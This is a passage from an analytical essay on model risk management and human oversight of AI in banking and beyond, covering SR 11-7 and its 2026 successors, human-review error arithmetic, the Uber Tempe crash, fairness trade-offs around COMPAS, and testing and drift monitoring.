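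McKinsey reported that Risk Dynamics had used the framework on thousands of models, but these were traditional models, so that record is not evidence that the 12 changes and six additions are enough for machine learning. The stories about unnamed banks show that such failures happen, but not how often.

By 2020 the method had spread well beyond finance. *Derisking AI by design* (Aristi Baquero, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2020), another McKinsey article, describes a North American energy company that found thousands of analytics projects running with no clear oversight, at some risk to health and safety. The company appointed a model manager, whose team set out to identify models, list them centrally, rank them, write standards for building and documenting them, review and monitor them, and assign responsibilities. Although the company used models for purposes such as producing better coal,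 this process is very close to SR 11-7. Haq's chapter on managing model risk shows that the vocabulary had spread too.

### What the process takes for granted

SR 11-7 works best when a model has clear boundaries, a stated purpose and a known owner, and when it changes slowly. The loan model meets all these conditions. Aristi Baquero and colleagues argued in a sidebar that the traditional method is insufficient, but most of their objections concern systems that don't meet them.

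The most obvious problem was speed. Banks typically assessed a model once every one to five years, and a review could take six to 12 weeks after development had finished. A fraud model might need retraining every week to keep up with new scams, so developers would have produced at least six more versions by the time validators approved one. This criticism applies more to the banks than to the regulators, who had asked for continuing monitoring and a new validation after any material change. But validators could never keep up with a model that changed materially every week.

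It was harder to tell which models needed oversight when AI came inside other software. Aristi Baquero and colleagues imagined a sales organisation that switches on a new AI feature in a monthly update from its supplier, without noticing that the feature creates privacy problems in several countries. Nobody has decided to acquire a model, so nobody owns it or adds it to the inventory. Banks could miss even the models they built themselves. In its 2019 article, McKinsey described a model-risk team that was certain its bank used no machine learning, until it found that the innovation department had been building models for fraud and cybersecurity.

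Validators check a model against its intended use. Aristi Baquero and colleagues noted that a chatbot can count as a "model" under the banking definition, although the usual methods are hard to apply to it. A bank can document that its chatbot answers questions about accounts, but customers will ask whatever they like. Intended use is even harder to define for a general language model, and a bank's best option may be to approve particular uses one at a time.

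McKinsey's remedy was to build controls into development, with separate approvals before building, implementation and launch. Risk managers would rely more on the developers' own tests and spend their time reviewing them. This is faster, and SR 11-7 allowed developers to do some validation work if an independent party examined it critically. The danger is that the independent party comes to depend on test reports written by the developers it is supposed to challenge.

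One of the article's own examples shows what could be lost without traditional independent review. A food manufacturer built a model to forecast demand, and it seemed to beat the company's experts. Before launch, an outside reviewer found that the model's inputs accidentally included the actual demand. Without that input, the model did worse than the experts. The company had to redesign it, so Aristi Baquero and colleagues reasonably use the story to show how expensive late discoveries are.

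Another limitation of the bank template, which McKinsey did not discuss at length, is that its first purpose was to protect the bank. The regulators' examples of the consequences of model risk were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Other laws protect borrowers from discrimination, and a good validator would consider them, but a company that copied the method into hiring or health care would still be copying a procedure designed first to protect the institution. This may be one reason the wider literature emphasizes the company's own losses.

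### The regulators start again

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance, and the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, has the same title as the 2011 document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but is much less prescriptive. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described the change as a shift towards "a more flexible, principles-based approach".

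The revised guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis. It drops the annual review and describes the model inventory as "common industry practice" rather than something banks "should" maintain. An urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also redefined model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which leaves even less room to count a borrower's losses.

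A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay within scope, including the loan model. For language models and agents, the regulators told banks only to use their existing risk management and governance to determine appropriate controls. They also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. The regulators thereby acknowledged that the old method did not fit the newest systems, but gave banks the least guidance on them.

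The OCC returned to those systems on 4 November 2026 with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework for the examiners who evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", or SI. US federal agencies have used this term for AI in general since an executive order of 29 September 2026. In a footnote to the framework, the OCC says that SI covers the technologies previously known as artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and one of the OCC's own examples is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments.

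That example also shows the framework's clearest difference from SR 11-7. In 2011 the regulators treated complexity as a source of risk. The OCC now suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" (how far it acts in people's place) and the degree of human oversight. The simple payment agent could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes deterministic rule-based software from its definition of a model.

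Much of the 2011 process is recognisable in the framework's 16 components. They begin with a defined purpose and a risk classification, and include testing, performance monitoring, documentation, and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, also mentions a complete inventory and accountable owners for each use.

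| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Any method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Complex quantitative methods, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Generative and agentic AI |
| What raises the risk | Complexity, uncertain inputs, wide use, large impact | Complexity, assumptions and data quality, weighed with the model's purpose and financial exposure | Serious consequences, more agency for the system, less human oversight |
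| When to check | Before first use, then at least yearly | Generally before first use, then as the model requires | Before deployment and after material changes, with monitoring that may run in real time |
| People's part in individual decisions | The bank analyses overrides | No advice on overrides | A person approves actions, or watches and can intervene |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | No criticism for non-compliance alone | A resource for examiners, with no new expectations for banks |

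The "Model Risk Management Extensions" component addresses the poor fit. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system's rate of change, its reliance on outside models that the supplier keeps updating, and its "non-determinism". A non-deterministic system can give different answers to the same question, which makes the 2011 sensitivity test harder to interpret because the output may change even when the input does not.

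The larger additions cover actions, whereas SR 11-7 dealt with estimates that people or other software decided how to use. A bank may now record who can start an agent, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do there and when a person must review or suspend it. With a human in the loop, someone approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Both arrangements depend on the person noticing a mistake. The OCC used a human in the loop for its own document, which it prepared with help from SI and which a human then "reviewed, edited, and approved".

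The framework relies heavily on the words "may" and "could". Even its overarching principle is only that a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the potential consequences grow. Morrison Foerster advised clients that the framework nevertheless shows what examiners may look at. In early December 2026, the framework was a month old, and it was too early to know whether banks would change much because of it.

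If the bank gives its loan model to an agent that collects payslips, runs the score, writes to the applicant and releases the money, the model still falls under SR 26-2, while the agent falls under the OCC framework. Because payments are hard to recover, an officer might have to approve each one. The bank might also test how quickly it can detect a fault, such as the system refusing every applicant, then suspend the agent and return the applications to its underwriters. SR 11-7 had offered little on this beyond procedures for responding to problems and a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

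## Could human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Requiring an officer to approve every payment protects the bank only if the officer notices the bad ones. The enterprise literature recommended several forms of human review and mostly assumed that reviewers would notice mistakes. Experiments from the same years and the investigation of a fatal car crash gave good reason to doubt that assumption.

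### Jobs for people

At the European bank described in McKinsey Quarterly, managers identified the situations in which a relationship manager or loan officer had to be "in the loop" before a recommendation reached the customer. The officer would look for special circumstances, such as a death in the family or financial difficulties, that made the recommendation ill-timed or inappropriate. This is a sensible job for a person, because the model probably doesn't know about those circumstances. But McKinsey gave no figures on how often the officers found such a case or were right to step in.

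Daugherty and Wilson's *Human + Machine* describes more human roles. "Trainers" teach the system, "explainers" make its results understandable to other people, and "sustainers" keep it working properly and responsibly. According to UXmatters' *Book Review* (2019), Daugherty and Wilson also tell leaders to use "human checkpoints", and their list of skills for the AI workplace includes "judgment integration", which means choosing what to do when the machine is uncertain. Their observation and case analysis of 450 organisations is a reasonable basis for describing new jobs, but it doesn't show what share of errors a sustainer catches. The reviewer for Air University Press liked the book but thought many of its proposals looked simplistic for such complicated technology.

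In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divided the work between people and machines differently. They treated AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. A decision also needs judgment, by which they meant working out how much each possible result is worth, and good judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. In the loan example, the model predicts p = 0.08, and the bank's managers exercise judgment when they decide that a good loan is worth $1,000 and a bad one costs $9,000. They can set these values once for thousands of applications, so on this view nobody necessarily has to check each score. A person is more useful when the stakes are hard to write down in advance.

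### Choosing a level of oversight

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) tried to tell companies how much human involvement a system needs. PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) grew out of a discussion paper of June 2018. As *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (2019), a short summary, shows, the first edition already had three models of oversight and a matrix for choosing between them. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), gave an example of each model:

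- Human in the loop: a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and then makes the final decision.
- Human over the loop, another name for on the loop: a driver changes the route on a satellite navigation system.
- Human out of the loop, which means that the system acts and nobody can override it: an online shop recommends products automatically.

The matrix has two axes, the probability and severity of harm, each either high or low. In PDPC's example, a shop wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, so the shop can automate them without human oversight.

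That is an easy case, and PDPC did not assign a level of oversight to the other three corners of the matrix. A mortgage model that very rarely refuses a good applicant would belong in the high-severity, low-probability corner, where a company most needs advice. In a footnote, PDPC added other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether a person can take part meaningfully. It thought a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in a driverless car. It wanted safety-critical systems to let a person take control, with enough information to decide well, or to shut down safely where human control was not possible.

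Companies used the scheme. DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop, according to Computer Weekly. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, used two levels for one product. It kept a human in the loop to interpret the results, because doing so takes legal knowledge and mistakes are expensive. It kept a human over the loop to tune the model, because customers differed on whether they preferred more false alarms or more misses.

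In its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI named three approaches to human oversight, which TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona, lists as human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. "In command" is the broadest, covering the system's overall activity, its effects on society and the decision whether to use it at all. Someone in command of the loan model could decide that the bank should go back to underwriters, an option a clerk checking scores does not have.

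Both schemes help a company judge how badly a system needs a competent supervisor, but not whether the company has one. PDPC touched on that second question only in its footnote on feasibility and its advice on training staff.

### When review makes things worse

Human review can help only if the reviewer has information the model lacks or judges better from the same facts. The reviewer also needs enough time and information to use that advantage, and permission to reject the model's output. In practice, time is often short. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (remarks posted by the university's Ford School, 2025).

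Even a reviewer with all these advantages will sometimes overturn a decision that was right. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and overturns a share f of the right decisions. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A reviewer can catch many of a model's errors, rarely overturn its good decisions, and still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its good decisions. In 10,000 applications, the model makes 500 mistakes, and the reviewer corrects 200 of them. But the reviewer also wrongly overturns 285 of the 9,500 good decisions, so the total rises to 585 mistakes, or 5.85%.

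Review reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With the same reviewer, whose c/f is a little over 13, the results depend heavily on how good the model already is:

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong decision than a right one, just to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 19 |
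| 1% | 3.57% | 99 |

A reviewer who helps when the model is poor can make decisions worse when the model is good. A bank that improves its model but keeps the same review step may therefore be making its decisions worse without knowing it.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some cost a bank more than others. Suppose the 200 errors that the reviewer corrects are all loans that would have defaulted, and the 285 spoiled decisions all involve good applicants whom the reviewer turns away. If each default costs the bank $9,000 and each lost applicant costs it $1,000, review saves $1.8 million and costs $285,000. Keeping the reviewer would make commercial sense for the bank even though total mistakes increase, but it would harm the 285 applicants wrongly refused loans.

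### What people did with a risk score

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran some of the most relevant experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they built a tool that estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant estimated the same risk for 25 real defendants whose outcomes were on record. Some saw only a description of the defendant, and the others also saw the tool's estimate.

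Participants working alone wrongly gave a risk of at least 50% to 17.7% of the defendants who did not violate the terms of their release. Seeing the tool's estimates reduced this figure to 14.8%, but simply copying them would have reduced it to 10.1%. Only 23.7% of those who saw the estimates outperformed the tool over their 25 cases.

Participants were also poor judges of when to depart from the tool's estimates. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases. They raised the tool's estimate for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white ones. Green and Chen traced these departures to facts such as prior arrests, which were more common among the black defendants. The tool already accounted for prior arrests, so the participants were counting them twice.

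Later that year, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They had 1,156 people assess defendants and another 732 assess loans issued by Lending Club, an American lender. Each participant predicted 40 outcomes under one of six conditions. A prediction scored 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Predicting a 20% chance of default would therefore score 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. The table shows average scores for four of the conditions and for the model alone.

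| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's estimate | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made their own prediction, then saw the estimate and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the estimate, then learned the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Again, no group performed as well as the model. Participants could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own performance in any condition.

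However, someone who answered 50% every time, without reading any files, would score 0.75, about the same as the unaided participants. Always answering 30% would score roughly 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the loans, slightly more than the participants who merely saw the model's estimate. The participants were amateurs at a difficult forecasting task, and an experienced underwriter might do much better. They also had almost no information that the model lacked, and in the loan experiment they saw exactly the same seven facts. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against asking someone to second-guess a model from the same data, but much weaker evidence against relying on McKinsey's loan officer, who may know about the death in the family.

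Evidence about professionals is more mixed. Green and Chen describe a case in Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consult a risk tool in 2011. The tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but judges granted it to about 35% at most, and the rate then drifted back towards its old level. The judges were clearly willing to reject the tool's recommendations, but this does not show whether they were right to. Green (2021) discusses a more encouraging case from child welfare, in which a software fault produced wrong risk scores for some families. The staff who screened reports of maltreatment had access to other information about the families, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

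One problem with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's division of labour is that the machine's prediction can change the human judgment it was only meant to inform. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that seeing a risk score can make people give risk more weight against their other goals. A loan officer who sees "12% chance of default" may start to care more about defaults and less about the applicant's need for the money.

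### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

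| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a video |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and the pedestrian would have been in an attentive driver's view |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and held back braking for one second |
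| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer away |

Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the crash, and by then it could not.

The NTSB estimated that the operator, had she been attentive, would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A human reviewer could therefore have caught this mistake. She was also free to brake without asking a manager, but she was not paying attention. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

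Uber had made itself very dependent on that attention. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos.

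The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. It cited research showing that they notice failures less often when failures are rare. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and most of those trips must have given the operator little to do. As the model improves and e falls, c is therefore likely to fall too, which would make review less effective than the formula suggests with a fixed c.

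In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB put the operator's failure to monitor the road first, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described a danger in cases like this. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains it, the person nearest the machine takes the blame and the technological system is protected. Elish was thinking of people who had limited control over what the system did, so the operator in Tempe is an imperfect example, because she could have put her phone away. The description would fit a loan officer better if the bank expected 200 approvals a day and then blamed the officer for one that was reported in the newspapers.

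### Can better design rescue human review?

A defender of human oversight could reasonably blame these failures on badly designed jobs. In Tempe, a second driver or a supervisor who watched the videos might have helped. Some evidence supports several improvements.

One way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to have them assess each file before they see the system's estimate. In Green and Chen's larger experiment, this was the only variation that did significantly better than just showing the estimate, and it produced the smallest racial disparities. The gain in accuracy was small, however, and the method takes longer because reviewers must assess every file themselves.

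PDPC and McKinsey's bank both recommended training. PDPC wanted staff who work directly with a model to learn how to interpret its output and detect bias in the data. The experiments suggest that the kind of training matters a good deal. When people made their own predictions first, those predictions improved after they had seen the model's estimates for other cases. But telling people the true outcome after every case made their predictions worse. Many reacted to the yes-or-no results by predicting 0% or 100%. People seem to find it hard to accept that a risk of 30% can be a good estimate even when the borrower defaults.

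Selective referral offers a larger gain, at least on paper. PDPC suggested that systems could report a confidence level with each prediction. Suppose the bank sends its officer only the 1,000 least certain of those 10,000 applications, and these contain half of the model's 500 errors. With the same skill as before, the officer corrects 100 errors and reverses about 22 correct decisions. The total falls to about 422 mistakes, compared with 585 when the officer reviewed everything, and the officer has ten times as long for each file. But nobody reviews the other 250 errors, which the model made with high confidence. Unusual applicants misjudged in this way would be missed, although McKinsey's safety net was supposed to help them.

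*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reverses this idea. In its experiment, the person made a prediction first, and an algorithm then decided whether to show the risk score based on how likely the score was to be more accurate than the person's prediction. People advised this way did better than people who saw the score every time. This is promising, but the participants were again Mechanical Turk workers, and the algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes to learn when its advice helps.

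Reviewers also need authority to stop the system, though the Tempe crash shows that this authority achieves little alone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on and gradually removed the delay from its own software. It also let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. These safeguards worked whether or not the operator was looking, like the cap on transactions that PwC had recommended for trading algorithms in 2017.

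Two critics proposed that anyone relying on human reviewers should have to show that the review works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argued for using human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. Walter cited an experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Green reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some emphasized officials' discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. He argued that people often could not provide the oversight these policies required, and that their presence then served to justify faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval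 before adopting the system.

A bank could start gathering such evidence quite cheaply by slipping old applications with known outcomes into an officer's queue, including some that the model got wrong, and counting how often the officer overturns the model's correct and incorrect decisions. This would give the bank estimates of c and f for its own staff, which are better than estimates borrowed from Mechanical Turk workers. It would still have no outcomes for applicants it had refused.

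Despite this advice, policymakers still rely on human reviewers. Spatola wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (May 2026) that a human in the loop was becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. The OCC's framework of November 2026 also relies on people who approve or watch. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Singapore has kept its 2020 framework for predictive AI and added others for generative AI and agents. The framework for agents, launched in January 2026, emphasises human accountability (Rahmat Lim, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

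Agents put more strain on reviewers than loan models do. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, two of them are wrong, and a person with the same c and f as before must approve each step. On average, the person will stop the agent about six times when nothing is wrong and catch 0.8 of the two mistakes. After a few days, most people would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Even an attentive reviewer has to understand what each step does. Technical alignment researchers were already studying how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

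## What did testing and monitoring check, and what did they assume?

The enterprise literature expected tests to find many of the faults that reviewers would miss, because a loan officer sees one application at a time, while a test can cover thousands of old applications before the bank answers a new one. The loan model's tests follow a natural order, from accuracy on past loans to alarms on the live system.

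### Accuracy, and something to compare it with

The bank first tests the model on loans it kept out of training. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when defaults are rare. If 8% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 92% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Testers often prefer a measure called concordance. They pair borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid and count how often the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

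COMPAS was mediocre by this measure. Northpointe reported a concordance of 68%, while ProPublica found 63.6% using the tool's low, medium and high categories and 66.4% using the full ten-point scale. Northpointe's study quoted a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. ProPublica also cited researchers who had reviewed 19 such tools in 2013. For most of the tools, they found only one or two American studies of whether the tool worked, often by its developers, which is a good argument for independent validation.

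Next the bank needs something to compare its model with. McKinsey suggested "challenger" models, which use a different algorithm on the same problem. If a plain logistic regression with ten inputs does as well as a random forest with 100, the bank has little reason to accept the random forest's extra complexity. But a challenger is usually trained on the same records as the original model, so faults in those records affect both. The food manufacturer's forecasting model had accidentally received the actual demand as an input, and a challenger with the same input would also have looked superb.

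*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests by engineers at Google, recommended testing each important "slice" of the data separately, because averages can hide poor results in one slice. For example, a model's global accuracy could rise by 1% while its accuracy in one country fell by half. The paper suggested limits such as an error rate below 5% in every slice. One Google team interviewed for the paper had been relying heavily on its own use of the product, and realised only during the interview that it had no way of noticing poor predictions confined to a single country.

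### What would make the loan model fair?

Slicing the results by race, sex or age turns a test of accuracy into a test of fairness. The bank then has to decide which numbers ought to be equal. McKinsey listed four common definitions:

- Demographic blindness: the model uses only inputs that have very little correlation with membership of a protected group.
- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group.
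- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group. This share is the true-positive rate.
- Equal odds: the true-positive rates are equal, and so are the false-positive rates, meaning the shares approved among people who would not repay.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Half of group A would repay, but only 20% of group B would, perhaps because its members have less secure jobs. The model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups.

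| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, approved | 50 | 80 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 45% | 24% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 89% | 67% |

This model satisfies equal odds, but it fails demographic parity because it approves group A nearly twice as often as group B. It also fails predictive parity, a test McKinsey left out, which requires approved applicants from every group to be equally likely to repay. A third of approved borrowers in group B default, compared with a ninth in group A.

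Fixing either failure would create another. To reach demographic parity, the bank could approve 450 people in group B, but only 200 people in that group would repay, so at least 250 loans would go bad. To reach predictive parity while still approving 160 good applicants in group B, it would have to cut the bad loans there from 80 to 20. The false-positive rate in group B would then be 2.5%, and applicants who would default would be four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

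McKinsey told banks to decide first what counts as fair, and said the choice might depend on the model's use. This was sound advice, but the article did not mention that the four definitions of fairness conflict, so a manager could easily have concluded that a careful bank would meet all of them.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe had this argument about risk ratings for defendants. ProPublica objected to unequal false-positive rates, which were 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe replied that the ratings had predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63% of those who were black and 59% of those who were white reoffended. Both sets of figures are in ProPublica's own tables.

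Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could both be right. For any tool that sorts people into high and low risk,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

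In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (63%) and FNR (28%) for white defendants as for black defendants, the formula shows that the false-positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. That is still far below the 45% for black defendants, so Northpointe could not have removed the gap by fixing its software.

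Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They asked for three things:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% should reoffend.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
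3. Balance for the positive class: so should people who do.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of judges, and a bank that went back to its underwriters would face the same conflict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out another exception to Chouldechova's result, a system that makes no false-positive errors. For a bank, that would mean never lending to anyone who later defaults, which in practice would mean making very few loans.

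These theorems do not settle who was right about COMPAS. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and a good reason to be wary of them is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. ProPublica counted 805 black defendants wrongly rated higher risk and 990 correctly rated low. If the police had arrested another 1,000 black people, all plainly low risk, the false-positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 29% without anybody's score changing.

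Chouldechova showed that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates can mean that people in one group who would never have reoffended are treated more harshly, on average, than such people in another group. This matters to them even if the scores are calibrated. She also wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. That seems right, because statistics can show how much a court's mistakes burden each group, but the court has to decide whom it is willing to burden.

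The underlying data have problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters had assembled their sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected predictive values but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova used the same data, so her base rates are probably too high, but her argument depends only on their being different. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded a smaller error affecting four of 10,985 defendants. A harder problem is that the data count a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce the difference.

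COMPAS also did badly on Northpointe's preferred kind of test when ProPublica compared men and women. Of those rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Altered inputs and release checks

The consultancies wrote much less about robustness. In *Controlling AI*, by Sokalski and colleagues, Cathy O'Neil asks for an algorithm whose results do not depend "on small changes in starting assumptions", but the report does not describe a test for this.

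A bank could run a simple test of this kind by looking for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. The earlier applicant had p = 0.12, just above the threshold. Because the logistic formula gives years in the current job a weight of −0.1, it would approve the same person with a little over two more years there. If the bank doesn't check employment dates, applicants and brokers may discover this change themselves. With a complicated model, the tester has to search for such changes by trial and error, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

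Breck and colleagues covered the step from a tested model to a live one in far more detail. They proposed 28 tests, seven each for the data, the model, the infrastructure and monitoring. Some are very basic, such as writing down what the data should look like, for example that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, so that software can reject anything else. Another is an automatic check that compares each new model with the previous version and with a fixed set of past cases, and blocks it if quality has dropped.

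A model that passes the gate goes through a "canary" release. The bank might send 2% of applications to the new model and the rest to the old one, then gradually raise the new model's share if no problems appear. This quickly reveals a model that crashes or rejects every applicant, but not one that makes bad loans, because defaults take months or years to arrive.

Breck and colleagues also wanted teams to be able to roll back to the previous model quickly and safely, and to practise doing so outside emergencies. A rehearsed rollback probably comes closer to control in the ordinary sense than any other check in this literature.

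Each test earns half a point if a team runs it by hand and documents the results, and a full point if it runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with perfect marks for its data, model and infrastructure but one point for monitoring scores 1 out of 7. This stops teams from hiding a neglected area. But every test counts the same, so the single test on fairness to different groups of users is worth no more than the one on computing speed and memory.

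Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no more than 80% of them had implemented any given test. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that produced its model's inputs. Another, working on speech, was confident its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed, after a long pause, that it had not considered this. These stories are decent evidence that a checklist helps even expert engineers notice omissions. Breck and colleagues reported that teams' scores generally matched other impressions of their systems, but not whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures.

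### Watching for drift

After release, the first check is whether the live model receives the inputs it was trained to use. Banks often calculate an input one way for training and another way for live applications. A customer's "average balance" might come from month-end statements in the training data and from daily records in the live system. Breck and colleagues called the test for this mismatch perhaps the most important of their 28 tests and the least implemented, although such errors had caused problems for many teams. To run it, a team saves a sample of live inputs, recalculates them with the training code and checks whether the values are identical.

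The next question is whether the applicants have changed. Sokalski and colleagues asked for continuous monitoring that would detect drift, but gave no formula. Credit-risk teams already had one, the population stability index (PSI). They sort people into bins, by score or by some attribute, and compare the share expected in each bin, e, with the actual share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose half the applicants were under 35 when the bank built its model, and 70% are now. The younger bin contributes 0.20 × ln(0.70/0.50), or about 0.07, and the older bin contributes −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50), or about 0.10, so the index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher value indicates a major shift.

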